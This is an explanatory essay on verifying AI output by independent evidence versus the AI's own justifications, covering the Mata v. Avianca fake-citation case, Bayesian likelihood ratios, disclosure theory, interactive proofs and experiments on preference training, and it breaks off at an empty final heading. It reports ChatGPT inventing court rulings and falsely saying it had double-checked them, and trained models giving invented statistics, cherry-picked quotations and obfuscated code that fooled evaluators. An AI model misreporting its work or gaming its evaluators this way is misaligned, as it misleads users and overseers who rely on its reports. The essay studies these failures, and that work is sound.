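# Checking an AI's claims by independent evidence or by the AI's own justifications

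## Two ways to check what an AI says

AI systems such as OpenAI's ChatGPT answer questions, write programs, prove theorems and draft research papers. They usually give reasons for their results, such as an explanation, a few sources or a written proof. Someone checking a result can judge those reasons or look for independent evidence, such as a public record, a test or an experiment. The two methods can lead to different conclusions. A well-documented example is *Mata v. Avianca*, a lawsuit in the federal court for the Southern District of New York.

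Roberto Mata sued the airline Avianca, alleging that a serving cart had struck his knee during a flight. Avianca asked the court to dismiss the suit because Mata had filed too late under the Montreal Convention, a treaty on international air travel. His lawyer, Steven Schwartz, wanted precedents holding that an airline's bankruptcy pauses the time limit. Judge P. Kevin Castel recounts in his *Opinion and Order on Sanctions* of June 2023 that the firm's research service gave limited access to federal cases, so Schwartz turned to ChatGPT, which he took for a "super search engine". He asked for case law supporting the argument, then for more, and ChatGPT described decisions that no court had issued. The firm's filing of 1 March 2023 cited several of them, including *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, supposedly a 2019 ruling of the federal appeals court for the Eleventh Circuit.

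Schwartz asked ChatGPT whether *Varghese* was a real case, and then asked for the source. In the replies printed by The New Republic, ChatGPT said that *Varghese* was real and that, after "double-checking", it had found that the case "does indeed exist" in Westlaw and LexisNexis, two large legal databases. The software developer Simon Willison (2023), in *Lawyer cites fake cases invented by ChatGPT, judge is not amused*, objected that the chatbot could not double-check anything. Its claim to have checked was just more generated text, of the kind that often follows when one person asks another "are you sure?"

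Searches outside ChatGPT gave the opposite result. Avianca's lawyers could not find *Varghese* in Westlaw, and its docket number belonged to a different case in the federal courts' electronic records. The court also searched and could not find several of the cited cases. The clerk of the Eleventh Circuit confirmed that the ruling was not authentic and that no party called Varghese had appeared there since electronic filing began in 2010.

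In his May 2023 *Affidavit*, Schwartz swore that ChatGPT had "assured the reliability" of its content, and he admitted that he had not confirmed the sources. People often retell this version of the story. Twelve days later, however, he declared that he had asked ChatGPT about its reliability only after the court threatened sanctions, that he already suspected the answer, and that the reply confirmed his suspicion. Judge Castel held these shifting accounts against him and also established that Schwartz had looked for *Varghese* himself, had not found it, and had kept quiet about that. So Schwartz had checked the citation independently and set the result aside. Castel ordered him, his colleague Peter LoDuca and their firm to pay a $5,000 penalty, and other courts have since dealt with similar invented citations.

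### Claim, justification and independent evidence

A *claim* is a statement that an AI puts forward as true. Here, ChatGPT claimed that the Eleventh Circuit decided *Varghese* and let a bankruptcy pause the deadline for suing. A *justification* is the argument, explanation or write-up that the AI gives to support its claim. ChatGPT's justification consisted of the excerpts from the ruling, the citation, and the reply about double-checking. Evidence about a claim is *independent evidence* if the AI making the claim did not write, select or control the content of that evidence. The clerk's records are independent evidence, and so is the printed volume of rulings in which *Varghese* should have appeared.

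Reading the justification could still have helped. Castel read the text that the lawyers eventually submitted as the *Varghese* opinion and called its legal analysis "gibberish". The text begins with Susan Varghese suing over a death, then turns to Anish Varghese, whom an airline had refused to board. A careful reader could have rejected the case on those grounds alone. But a coherent text would have been only weak evidence that judges had written it. Newer models routinely write coherent legal prose.

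A database search can also miss errors. The invented opinion cited some real decisions, with correct names and citations, for points they do not contain. Anyone who looked up only the names would have found nothing wrong. A check has to test the claim in question, which here meant reading the decisions.

What can serve as independent evidence depends on the kind of claim:

- For a factual answer, such as the date of a ruling, it can be the court's own register.
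- For a program, it can be the result of running the program on tests that somebody else wrote. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, counted a program as correct only if it passed every one of a set of tests, on average 34 per problem, that people had designed without time pressure.
- For a mathematical proof, it can be a formal proof check, in which a program such as Lean verifies that each step of a proof in a formal language follows from the rules. The AI may write every line of the proof and still has no influence on the verdict, though somebody must make sure that the formal statement is the theorem people care about.
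- For a scientific finding, it can be a new measurement. If an AI reports that a compound slows the growth of a bacterium, a laboratory can grow fresh cultures with and without it.

### How much the AI controls

Independence is a matter of degree, because an AI can control some parts of a piece of evidence and not others. An explanation with nothing else to support it is the least independent, since the AI writes all of it. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, Jingyi Sun (2026) distinguishes an explanation's plausibility, which is how sensible it looks to people, from its faithfulness, which is how well it reflects the computation behind the answer. An explanation can be persuasive without being faithful. Even a faithful explanation doesn't establish that the answer is true, since it can describe how the model reached a wrong answer without making the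 error apparent.

When an AI supports a claim with a quotation, the words come from a person or institution outside the AI, but the AI selects them. *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* (Menick, Trebacz, Mikulik and colleagues, 2022) describes GopherCite, an early system that did this, using software to guarantee that each quotation matched its source word for word. Asked what drinking Red Bull gives you, GopherCite answered "wings" and accurately quoted the company's slogan. Human raters marked the answer as plausible and supported, though it is false. On a set of questions built around popular falsehoods, raters found 59% of the system's answers plausible and supported, but when they judged the same answers against reference answers, they rated only 22% truthful and informative.

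Part of the trouble was that answers needed a supporting quotation. No web page states that Red Bull does not make wings grow, so there was nothing to quote in support of the true answer. Menick and colleagues also warned of cherry-picking. A quotation from one study looks convincing to a reader who does not know that several other studies failed to get the same result.

A link gives the reader the whole page, including whatever the AI left out. But the AI still chooses the page, and sometimes the page doesn't exist. In *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026) checked the links that ten AI systems from 2024 and 2025 gave as sources. Depending on the system, 3% to 13% of the links led nowhere and had no record in the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages, so they had probably never existed. Three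 models that could use a link-checking tool reduced their share of dead links to below 1%. But a working link doesn't show that the page supports the claim. *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines* (2026), a survey of research on AI search, cites an audit that classed about 11% of 98,020 separate claims as insufficiently supported.

In a separate search, the person picks the database and the search terms, so the AI no longer decides what turns up. Avianca's lawyers did this with a court database, which is a favourable case because clerks control what goes into it. On the open web, the page a person finds may have been written by an AI, possibly the same one. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026) reports that a detection program classified as AI-generated about 16% of the sources that four AI search engines cited. The share may be different among pages that people find for themselves. An AI-written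 page can be accurate, but it may also repeat the error the reader is trying to catch and so appear to confirm it.

A test that someone else wrote is a stronger check, since its author decides in advance what counts as a correct result. Tests that the AI writes for itself are less reliable. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) describes an experiment in which four models wrote test suites from a task description. Their suites passed the correct human program in only 30% to 56% of cases. The suites by Fable 5, an Anthropic model, did best on this measure, but they failed only 13% of the wrong programs that Fable 5 had written for the same requests. That 13% is based on seven code repositories, and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 1% to 29%. Even so, a pass from such a suite is poor evidence that the program works.

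*The Quality of Claude AI-authored Python Tests* (2026) compared AI-written and human-written tests one by one, using four methods of evaluation, and found the AI's tests no weaker. This is compatible with *BOBA*, which does not show that models are bad at writing tests in general. The 2026 paper treats tests mainly as protection against later changes that break working code, and a test can do that job well even if its author misunderstood what the program was for.

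The AI has the least control over evidence from a new experiment because it cannot write the outcome, though it may have proposed the hypothesis or designed the procedure. The US National Academies' *Reproducibility and Replicability in Science* (2019) distinguishes two terms that people often use interchangeably. *Reproduction* means obtaining a reported result again from the same data and code. *Replication* means testing the result again with new data or a new experiment. Suppose an AI reports that a drug lowered blood pressure in 200 patients. Rerunning its analysis on the same 200 records is reproduction, and it would expose a number that the AI had made up. But if the code swaps the treated and untreated groups, the rerun will repeat the mistake. Treating 200 new patients and analysing the results afresh is replication, which could reveal the mistake.

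This order ranks evidence by how much control the AI has over it, not by how strong it is. An AI's explanation that 391 is not prime because it equals 17 times 23 is conclusive once the reader checks the multiplication. An experiment, though, can be small or badly run, and the National Academies point out that a single replication can neither conclusively refute a finding nor guarantee it.

### Errors of the checker, and where they come from

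To compare ways of checking, researchers need to measure how often each one fails. The *false positive rate* is the share of wrong outputs that a checker accepts as correct. If a reviewer reads 50 wrong programs and approves 20 of them, the rate is 40%. A reviewer who rejects everything has a rate of zero, so the rate means little without the number of correct outputs the reviewer rejected.

*Overreliance* is accepting an AI's output when it is wrong, as when a doctor follows an incorrect AI diagnosis. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, stress that the term refers to what people do, not how much they trust the AI. By that standard, Schwartz overrelied on ChatGPT whichever of his accounts is true, because he cited the cases. Ibrahim and colleagues use the episode as an example and describe the lawyers as unaware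 that the citations were false, but Castel found that Schwartz had strong reason to suspect the truth and avoided confirming it.

The chance of such errors depends partly on how developers train the model. *Preference training* adjusts a model to produce outputs that people prefer, or that a model of their ratings scores highly. Its best-known form is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In the usual procedure, as Wen and colleagues describe it, people rate outputs and developers train a second model to predict the ratings. The developers then adjust the first model to produce outputs that the second model scores highly. If hurried raters prefer a wrong answer with a confident explanation to a right answer with a hesitant one, the training makes confident explanations more common, whether or not the answers become more accurate.

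A model with this history gives justifications that are shaped partly by what people find convincing. They may still be a good guide, since people often find an argument convincing because it is sound. When does a convincing justification show that a claim is true, and what does outside evidence add?

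## Theory: what a convincing argument can and cannot show

A convincing argument is evidence for a claim only if true claims come with convincing arguments more often than false claims do. The strength of the evidence depends on the ratio of these two rates, and Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability after new evidence, gives the exact relation.

### Bayes' rule and the likelihood ratio

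Let P(true) be the probability that a reader gives a claim before seeing the argument for it. Let P(convincing | true) be the probability that the argument would convince this reader if the claim is true. Then

P(true | convincing) = P(convincing | true) × P(true) / P(convincing)

The same formula holds with "false" in place of "true". Dividing one equation by the other cancels P(convincing) and leaves

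posterior odds = prior odds × P(convincing | true) / P(convincing | false)

The fraction on the right is the *likelihood ratio*, which is how much more often the sign appears when a claim is true than when it is false. Its denominator is the reader's false positive rate.

In an invented example, an AI is right 60% of the time on some kind of question, so the prior odds that a claim is true are 1.5. Its arguments convince a certain reader 90% of the time when it is right and 30% of the time when it is wrong. The likelihood ratio is therefore 3, the posterior odds are 4.5, and a claim with a convincing argument is true with probability 82%. If the AI becomes better at arguing but no better at answering, so that it convinces the reader 60% of the time when it is wrong, the ratio drops to 1.5 and the probability to 69%, though the reader feels just as convinced. If an outside test passes 90%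 of true claims and 5% of false ones, its likelihood ratio is 18, and a claim that passes is true with probability 96%.

The same figures, as counts for 1,000 claims of which 600 are true:

| Sign | True claims with the sign | False claims with the sign | Share true if the sign is present | Share true if it is absent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Argument that convinces 30% of the time when wrong | 540 | 120 | 82% | 18% |
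| Argument that convinces 60% of the time when wrong | 540 | 240 | 69% | 27% |
| Outside test that 5% of false claims pass | 540 | 20 | 96% | 14% |

The column for true claims has the same value in every row, so the differences between rows come entirely from the false claims. Someone who has seen only how well an AI explains its correct answers therefore cannot tell how strong its explanations are as evidence.

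The formula does not favour tests over arguments. The test suites that Fable 5 wrote in the *BOBA* experiment missed most of its own wrong programs, so passing them changes the odds very little. A reader can also combine an argument with a test. If the two err independently, their ratios multiply, and the combined ratio of 3 × 18 = 54 raises the probability to about 99%. If they tend to err on the same claims, the gain is smaller.

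In practice, the reader doesn't know how often an AI's wrong arguments convince people. To find out, somebody has to collect claims already known from another source to be true or false. So the weight a reader should give an argument they cannot fully check depends indirectly on independent evidence.

### Selected evidence

An argument can mislead even if every statement in it is true. In *What Evidence Filtered Evidence?*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007) imagines a clever arguer hired to sell a box that may contain a diamond. Boxes with diamonds have a blue stamp more often than empty ones, and the arguer points out that this box has the stamp. The law forbids the arguer to lie but not to leave things out. With enough signs to choose from, the arguer could lead a trusting buyer to any conclusion.

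Yudkowsky makes the problem precise with a biased coin. It comes up heads either two-thirds or one-third of the time, and both are equally likely at the start. Someone flips it ten times and reports that the fourth, sixth and ninth flips were heads. How likely is it that the coin favours heads? That depends on how the speaker picked the flips:

- If the speaker settled on those three flips before seeing any results, each head doubles the odds. They become 8 to 1, and the probability is 89%.
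- If the speaker wanted to suggest a bias towards heads, and would have named three heads whenever there were three to name, the report means little. A coin that favours heads produces at least three in ten flips 99.7% of the time, but a coin that favours tails does so 70% of the time. The probability is 59%.
- If the speaker listed every head, the other seven flips were tails, and the probability is 6%.

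So a listener has to consider both what the speaker reported and the fact that the speaker chose to report it. The reader of an AI's justification seldom knows how its contents were selected. A model does not have to plan the cherry-picking that Menick and colleagues warned of, since training that rewards convincing answers can produce the same pattern.

One remedy is to hear from someone with the opposite motive, as courts do. Debate between AIs uses the same approach. Yudkowsky thinks that two clever arguers are almost as good as one curious inquirer when there are only two boxes, but less good when a question has many sides. Yudkowsky also warns against using selection as an excuse to ignore unwelcome arguments. The blue stamp is still evidence even if a clever arguer chose to mention it, and someone who already knows the best points on the other side has no reason to suppose that more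 are hidden.

### Cheap talk and verifiable disclosure

Economists study the same problem by modelling what the speaker wants. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* (Kartik, 2009) divides most of the theory into two groups by whether the speaker can lie.

In models of *cheap talk*, a sender can say anything without penalty, and the receiver cannot check it. In *Strategic Information Transmission*, Crawford and Sobel (1982) analysed a sender who knows a number and a receiver who acts on the sender's message. They proved that in equilibrium, where neither side can do better by changing its behaviour alone, the sender in effect reports only which of several ranges the number lies in.

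For example, suppose that a program's quality is equally likely to be any value between 0 and 1. The user wants an accurate estimate, while the AI that wrote the program does best if the user's estimate is 0.1 too high. Each side's loss grows with the square of the distance between the user's estimate and the estimate that side prefers. An exact report such as "0.52" is then worthless, because an AI with a program of quality 0.42 would also give it if the user believed such reports. A rough report can still be informative. Suppose the AI can report only "below 0.3" or "above 0.3", so that the user estimates 0.15 or 0.65. If the true quality is exactly 0.3, the AI prefers an estimate of 0.4, which is equally far from both, so it gains nothing by switching reports. It prefers the low report if the quality is below 0.3 and the high report if it is above. If the AI preferred an estimate 0.25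 too high, no report would be informative. Crawford and Sobel's general result is that messages carry more information the closer the two sides' preferences are.

This result rests on strong assumptions, namely that the receiver knows how large the sender's bias is, that both reason without error, and that they meet only once. A sender who expects to meet the receiver again has a reputation to protect, which can keep the sender honest even when their interests differ.

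In models of *verifiable disclosure*, which Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom introduced separately in 1981, the sender can stay silent but cannot lie. Suppose five sellers have goods with certified scores from 1 to 5. The seller with a 5 shows the certificate. Buyers can then infer that a silent seller has at most a 4, so the seller with a 4 does better by showing it too. The same reasoning continues down the scale until buyers can infer that a silent seller has a 1. The buyers learn every score without testing anything, even though all the evidence comes from interested parties, and this is a serious argument for letting an AI supply its own evidence.

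But the reasoning works only if buyers know that every seller has a certificate, know what each seller wants them to believe, can read the certificates easily and assume the worst about silence. If some sellers never had their goods scored, buyers can't tell them apart from sellers who are withholding bad scores. Buyers also often fail to assume the worst. In *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) had people play a simple game of this kind. Senders disclosed favourable information and withheld the rest, and many receivers were not sceptical enough about the silence unless they got repeated feedback. Milgrom (2008), in *What the Seller Won't Tell You*, gives the example of a furnace salesman who shows a chart on which one model has a low lifetime cost. The shopper has to wonder what other charts the salesman chose not to show.

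An AI's justification falls somewhere between the two kinds of model, cheap talk and verifiable disclosure. An explanation that the reader cannot check is close to cheap talk. A citation works as a verifiable disclosure only if somebody looks it up or the system makes invention impossible, since ChatGPT was able to invent *Varghese*. Both kinds of model also assume that the sender knows the truth. An AI may be wrong and have no information about its error to disclose or withhold, in which case the reader can infer nothing from its silence about a flaw.

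### Arguments that a reader can check completely

None of this matters if the reader can verify every step. In *Argument Screens Off Authority*, Yudkowsky (2007) compares a famous geologist with a teenage delinquent, each making a surprising claim about rocks. If both only assert their claims, a listener reasonably believes the geologist more. But if both present full and equally good technical cases, the listener understands both cases and the references check out, the geologist's advantage almost disappears.

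His explanation is causal. The truth of a claim tends to produce good arguments for it, and the arguments produce expert belief. An expert's belief is informative because it points to arguments that the listener has not seen. Once the listener has the arguments, the belief adds nothing:

P(true | argument, expert belief) = P(true | argument)

The same thing happens with a pavement that is slippery 90% of the time when a sprinkler is on and never slippery when it is off. If the sprinkler runs for a tenth of the night, the chance that the pavement is slippery is 9% given only that it is night. Someone who already knows that the sprinkler is on learns nothing more about the pavement from knowing that it is night.

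A model's motives, training and past errors are therefore irrelevant to an argument that the reader has checked completely. The factors 17 and 23 show that 391 is not prime, even if the model that supplied them is wrong about everything else. Cook (2024), in *Asymmetric generation / verification costs*, gives a larger example. Recovering two 1,000-digit primes from their product is practically impossible, but checking a proposed answer takes a split second. A careful checker will always reject a wrong argument of this kind, so the denominator of the likelihood ratio is close to zero and the ratio is enormous.

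Yudkowsky argues that a good authority is more likely to know of any counterevidence, and that hearing the evidence a speaker considered does not reveal what the speaker missed. He adds that judging a step may take intuition that comes only with decades of experience. A commenter on the essay says popular cranks do well because their audiences wrongly believe they can follow the technical arguments. A single flaw can invalidate an argument, and a partial check may miss it. The equation holds for a reader who has checked everything, but a reader who only feels that way still does not know the argument's likelihood ratio.

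### Random challenges to an untrusted prover

Sometimes a checker can get near-certainty without following the reasoning at all. In an *interactive proof*, a verifier with little computing power questions a prover that may be far more powerful and may be lying. Oded Goldreich, Silvio Micali and Avi Wigderson devised one of the simplest in the 1980s. It concerns networks, meaning sets of points with lines between some of them. Two networks have the same structure if renaming the points of one turns it into the other. The prover claims that networks A and B have different structures, which the verifier may be unable to work out for large networks. They proceed as follows:

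1. The verifier secretly flips a coin to choose A or B.
2. The verifier renames the points of the chosen network at random and sends the result to the prover.
3. The prover answers "A" or "B".
4. They repeat this with a fresh coin flip each time, and the verifier rejects the claim at the first wrong answer.

If the structures differ, a sufficiently powerful prover can always tell which network it has received. If they are the same, a scrambled copy of A looks exactly like a scrambled copy of B, so the prover can only guess, however clever it is, and passes each round with probability one half. Its chance of passing 20 rounds on a false claim is 1 in 1,048,576. The verifier therefore knows before asking the first question that the likelihood ratio for passing all 20 rounds is more than a million.

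The prover gives no explanation here, and eloquence would not help it. It writes every answer, but it cannot control or see the coin flips. If it could see them, it could pass every round on a false claim.

Adi Shamir later extended the method by proving that interactive proofs with a fast verifier exist for every problem that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long the computation takes. The related PCP theorem states that a prover can rewrite any formal proof so that a verifier who reads only a few randomly chosen symbols will probably detect a false proof. But these methods require exactly stated claims, such as claims about networks or equations, and no one knows how to state "this essay is fair to its opponents" that exactly.

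### Claims without an outside test

Some claims can't be settled by any record or experiment, so a reader can assess them only by judging the argument. One example is an AI's claim that breaking a promise to someone who has died wrongs that person. Many conceptual claims are also of this kind. Philosophers assess a proposed definition of knowledge, for instance, by looking for cases that fit the definition but are plainly not knowledge.

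Independent evidence can still check some parts of an ethical argument. An argument against battery cages may depend on how caged hens behave, which zoologists can observe. A reader can also check that the conclusion follows from the premises, try the principle on cases that the AI did not choose, and look for the best opposing argument in other people's work. But nobody can measure how often wrong ethical arguments convince people, because that would require a set of ethical claims already sorted into true and false by some other method. The likelihood ratio exists in principle but its size is unknown, so it would be rash to treat the feeling of being convinced as strong evidence just because no better evidence is available.

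### How novices judge experts

For most claims, the reader can follow part of the argument and must take the rest on trust. The philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, asks how a novice can reasonably choose between two experts who disagree. He calls a statement *esoteric* if novices can't know whether it is true, and *exoteric* if they can find out. Since experts' premises are largely esoteric, a novice can seldom see directly that the premises are true and support the conclusion. Goldman lists five other kinds of evidence that a novice might use, beginning with what the novice can still learn from the arguments themselves. He wrote about human experts, and some of these kinds of evidence apply better to AI than others.

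If one expert answers every objection and a rival leaves objections unanswered, the first probably knows more, even if the novice cannot judge the answers. Goldman regards quick and smooth replies as a much weaker sign of expertise, since well-coached witnesses give them too. A language model replies quickly and smoothly whether it is right or wrong, so these qualities are almost no evidence that it is right. It can also produce a rebuttal to nearly any objection, so its success in answering objections is weaker evidence than a human expert's. One advantage of an AI over a busy human expert is that a novice can keep asking it to break an esoteric step into smaller ones, some of which may be exoteric.

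*Agreement from other experts* corresponds to asking a second AI. Goldman gives the mathematics. Let X and Y stand for the two experts each believing the claim. The likelihood ratio for both together is

[P(X | true) / P(X | false)] × [P(Y | X, true) / P(Y | X, false)]

If Y is a guru's blind follower, Y agrees with X whether or not the claim is true. The second factor is then 1, and Y's agreement adds nothing. The same is true of a second model that doesn't follow the first blindly but endorses 80% of its right answers and 80% of its wrong ones. If it endorsed 90% of the right answers and 45% of the wrong ones, the factor would be 2, enough to raise the 82% in the earlier example to 90%. Coady, in *When experts disagree*, objects that Goldman's principle about non-independent experts is not true in general and that Goldman's formal argument rests on an illegitimate assumption. Y's agreement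 still adds nothing whenever the second factor is 1. But a follower who chose this guru for good reasons does add something, so determining whether two AIs are independent enough to be worth consulting together requires measurement.

A novice can also rely on *appraisals by other experts*, including formal credentials. The closest equivalent for an AI is a benchmark score or an evaluator's report. A law degree is good evidence of related skills that no examiner tested, such as knowing not to invent cases, because the same training produces both the tested and untested skills. A model's exam result doesn't support that inference. Rankings based on users' votes are even weaker evidence that a model's answers are true, since they measure which answers people prefer.

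*Interests and biases* are often the easiest thing for a novice to find out about. Goldman cites research in which 38% of cancer drug studies sponsored by nonprofit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. An AI's developer has a financial interest, and preference training can give the AI itself something that works like an interest in the reader's approval. Goldman worries most about a bias that a whole field shares, because consulting more of its members will not expose it. Models from different companies may have the same problem if they have all gone through preference training.

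Goldman thinks the best source of evidence may be an expert's *track record*. A novice can use it even without being able to judge the expert's answers when they are given, because statements that only experts can judge (esoteric) can become statements that anyone can check (exoteric). In 2000 few people could have said whether Santa Fe would see a solar eclipse on 22 April 2130, but anyone standing there on the day will be able to tell. Similarly, a car owner who does not know how to repair an engine can tell whether it starts.

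Track records are easier to establish for AI models than for human experts. A juror cannot look up how often an expert witness has been right, whereas a researcher can give a model thousands of questions with known answers. The record may still be a poor guide, because companies replace their models, a model may have seen the test questions during training, and accuracy on questions people can already answer may not carry over to questions they cannot. Even a perfectly measured record supplies only the prior, such as the 60% in the earlier example, and does not show which 400 of the 1,000 answers are wrong.

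*No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, a later critique by another philosopher, goes further and argues that assessing the experts will not reliably take a novice from doubt to a better justified judgment, and that philosophers should give up the problem. That may be too pessimistic about track records. Goldman deliberately considers novices who lack the time, money or ability to investigate for themselves, but someone given a doubtful citation by an AI can often look it up.

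### Whether checking is easier than producing

How much people can safely delegate to AI depends on how hard the results are to check. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano (2022) argued from experience in research and development that "verification is much, much easier than generation in virtually every domain". He was responding to Yudkowsky's argument that people could not verify important proposals from advanced AI systems, such as contributions to alignment research.

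Wei's *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* gives the examples of Sudoku puzzles, which take a long time to solve but very little time to check, and a website like Instagram, which takes a team years to build although any user can quickly see whether it works. The best example for Christiano's side is a security flaw in a program. Finding one may take a specialist weeks, but somebody who claims to have found one can demonstrate the attack, which proves the flaw exists even to people who cannot follow the explanation. A checker can also send back work that is too obscure to judge and ask for a simpler version.

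John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, thinks Christiano is badly wrong. In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* (2024), he uses the goods in his house as an example. If he picked one at random and researched it in depth, he expects he would usually find it worse than it should be, in ways he had not noticed but would gladly have paid to fix. Because buyers don't notice these flaws, manufacturers have little reason to fix them. In the comments, he describes getting a sore neck at his desk. He had the evidence every day but didn't know what to look for, so he only later worked out that the screen was at a bad angle.

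A scientific paper is a stronger example, and it also comes up in the discussion below his post. If a paper reports that a particular protein mediates inflammation during skull surgery, a reader can look for statistical tricks or clumsily invented data. But more computing power or a more careful reading would not show whether the result is basically correct, because the paper alone does not contain enough information.

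Several commenters objected that Wentworth was attacking a different claim from Christiano's, which is that checking is *easier* than producing, not that it is *easy*. People can tell that a pepper grinder grinds pepper without being able to make one, and hidden flaws in a refrigerator count against Christiano's claim only if building a better refrigerator is easier than noticing them. Some also thought that the post misrepresented Christiano's views. Wentworth answered that with dangerous AI, a single property can be decisive. If people must be sure that a system is not deceiving them but cannot check this, being able to check everything else does not help.

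The objection about "easier" and "easy" is right, but it supports Christiano less than it seems to. A result that took a year to produce and takes a month to check is easier to check than to produce, but a reader with one free afternoon still can't check it fully. The important measure for that reader is how many wrong results would pass an afternoon's check.

How hard a claim is to check also depends on its form. "391 has a factor" and "this program has a security flaw" each need one example, which whoever makes the claim can supply. To check "this program has no security flaw" or "no good study contradicts this", the checker must rule out every possibility, while an author with something to hide needs only one place to hide it. An AI's justification usually includes a claim of this second form, even if only the unstated claim that it has left out nothing important. Christiano's evidence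 comes from research and development, where people check a design by building and running it as well as by reading the case for it, so much of the easy verification he has in mind relies on independent evidence.

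## Training experiments: how models come to give more convincing wrong answers

Training can change how often a model's wrong answers come with convincing arguments. In 2024, Wen and colleagues trained two small language models on a stand-in for human approval and had people judge the models' work from before and after training. The work became more convincing but hardly more correct.

A developer wants a model's answers to be correct, which Wen and colleagues call the oracle reward. Careful people with unlimited time could establish correctness, but at great expense. In practice, the developer can collect one person's hurried judgment, called the human reward. Even that is too expensive to collect for every output, so training uses an automatic proxy, usually the model that predicts human ratings in RLHF. People often notice when a model raises its proxy score without becoming more correct.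 For example, an older summarising model got high automatic scores for summaries that were barely readable. But a proxy trained on human judgments may miss the same errors people miss, and then people won't notice when a model exploits it.

### The tasks and the evaluators

The reading task used passages of about 5,000 tokens (word fragments), each with a question and two possible answers. The model had to choose an answer and argue for it. Wen and colleagues trained it in two separate runs, each with a different proxy. One proxy imitated people who had judged arguments about such passages. The other learned from Chatbot Arena, a website where users vote for the better of two models' replies.

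In the programming task, the model wrote Python programs for difficult algorithmic problems. There were too few human verdicts on such programs to train a proxy, so Wen and colleagues first watched how evaluators worked. The evaluators wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, so the proxy rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests in the benchmark. The proxy's verdicts had a correlation of 0.59 with the evaluators' verdicts, almost as high as the correlation among the evaluators themselves (0.63).

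For the reading task, 35 native English speakers, mostly teachers, writers, editors and college students, had three minutes to judge each answer and could read the passage as they did so. For the programming task, ten students of computer science or electronic engineering had ten minutes to judge each program and could run it on their own tests. Both groups earned more for correct verdicts. Wen and colleagues had already dropped recruits who agreed blindly or worked carelessly, and did not tell the evaluators which version of a model had produced an output.

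| Task and proxy | Wrong outputs approved, before and after | Rise in percentage points | All verdicts in error, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, proxy from judged arguments | 41.0%, 65.1% | 24.1 | 42.9%, 58.5% |
| Reading, proxy from Chatbot Arena | 46.7%, 70.2% | 23.5 | 40.8%, 48.2% |
| Programming | 29.6%, 47.9% | 18.3 | 31.3%, 45.7% |

Overall approval rose by 6.0, 9.4 and 14.3 percentage points respectively, while correctness barely changed. The false positive rates cover only the problems that both versions got wrong, so they do not reflect a change in which problems the model failed. Evaluators choosing between two answers were wrong 58.5% of the time, which is worse than random guessing. They were still making an effort, since they used the full three minutes on the reading task, and on the programs they spent slightly longer and wrote slightly more tests after the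 training than before it.

### How the wrong outputs got through

On the reading task, the model invented evidence both before and after training, but before training the inventions were sometimes nonsensical or irrelevant. Afterwards they included plausible statistics and quotations, and one evaluator cited the made-up statistics as the reason for agreeing. The trained model also picked real fragments of the passage that seemed to support the wrong answer, which misled people who looked at the text. Its arguments were more consistent too, whereas the untrained model sometimes made the easily caught mistake of starting out defending one answer and ending up defending the other.

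After training, the model's wrong programs had fewer helper functions and more tangled control flow, so evaluators could no longer find the error by reading and had to depend on their tests. The programs also contained fewer of the mistakes people look for first, such as reading past the end of a list. In one case, the untrained model's program passed 58.3% of the benchmark's tests but failed the first test its evaluator wrote. The trained model's program passed 26.8% of the benchmark's tests but passed every test its evaluator wrote.

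The evaluators' tests were independent evidence, but they were simple, and the training had rewarded programs for passing simple tests. The benchmark's much larger test suites did expose the faults. So an independent check is not enough if it resembles the one the model was trained to pass.

The programming figures allow a rough estimate of the likelihood ratio. Suppose that the evaluators, who are trained and have ten minutes and a computer, approve 80% of correct programs both before and after the model's training. Approval is then 2.7 times as common for correct programs as for wrong ones before training (80 / 29.6), and 1.7 times as common afterwards (80 / 47.9). If 35% of programs are correct, about the starting model's level, an approved program has a 59% chance of being correct before training and a 47% chance after. The 80% is an assumption, but the drop in the ratio does not depend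 much on it. Even if evaluators approved every correct program after training, the ratio would be only 2.1, which is still a drop unless they approved fewer than 62% of correct programs before training.

Wen and colleagues also trained a control model with rewards for true correctness instead of the proxy. Its correctness improved, and its false positive rate rose much less than under the proxy reward. On the reading task, its explanations were generally unconvincing, because the training hadn't rewarded convincing ones, and evaluators often marked themselves unsure. Someone judging only the explanations would have underrated this model.

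### Was the training realistic?

The models had about 7 billion parameters and date from 2023, and evaluators with an hour per item might have caught far more errors. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, who had set out to build on the experiment, raised a more serious objection. They went through the code and found that the training had cut each story off after a few hundred tokens. GPT-4o rated about 86% to 88% of the shortened stories as lacking enough information to settle the question. The proxies scored each argument using only the question and the two answers, without any of the story.

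So the model usually couldn't work out the right answer, and the proxy couldn't have identified it. In the rerun by Chandna and colleagues, the trained model gave the same letter, always A or always B, about 98% of the time. They then repeated the training with the Chatbot Arena type of proxy, full stories and a newer model, Llama 3.1, which had to reason before answering, and accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they went back to the shortened stories but kept the newer model, it learned little, though its accuracy did not fall as its reward rose.

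Wen and colleagues answered that they left the information out deliberately, because real evaluators with little time cannot check long articles either. This is somewhat persuasive as a description of evaluators, but less so as a defence of hiding most of the story from the model. The original paper also presents the training as ordinary practice and does not mention either choice.

The critique does not change the finding that people with the passage in front of them approved up to 70% of the wrong answers. It undermines the inference that ordinary preference training produces a model whose wrong answers are that convincing. The programming result looks sturdier because its proxy did run the programs, though the training cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may itself have encouraged dense code. Chandna and colleagues did not rerun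 the programming task or the part with human judges, and they accept that optimising for approval creates an incentive to mislead.

Together, the two papers suggest that training on approval favours persuasion when the model cannot find the right answer and the judge cannot recognise it. If both can, a correct answer is the easier way to win approval.

### Newer models and AI judges

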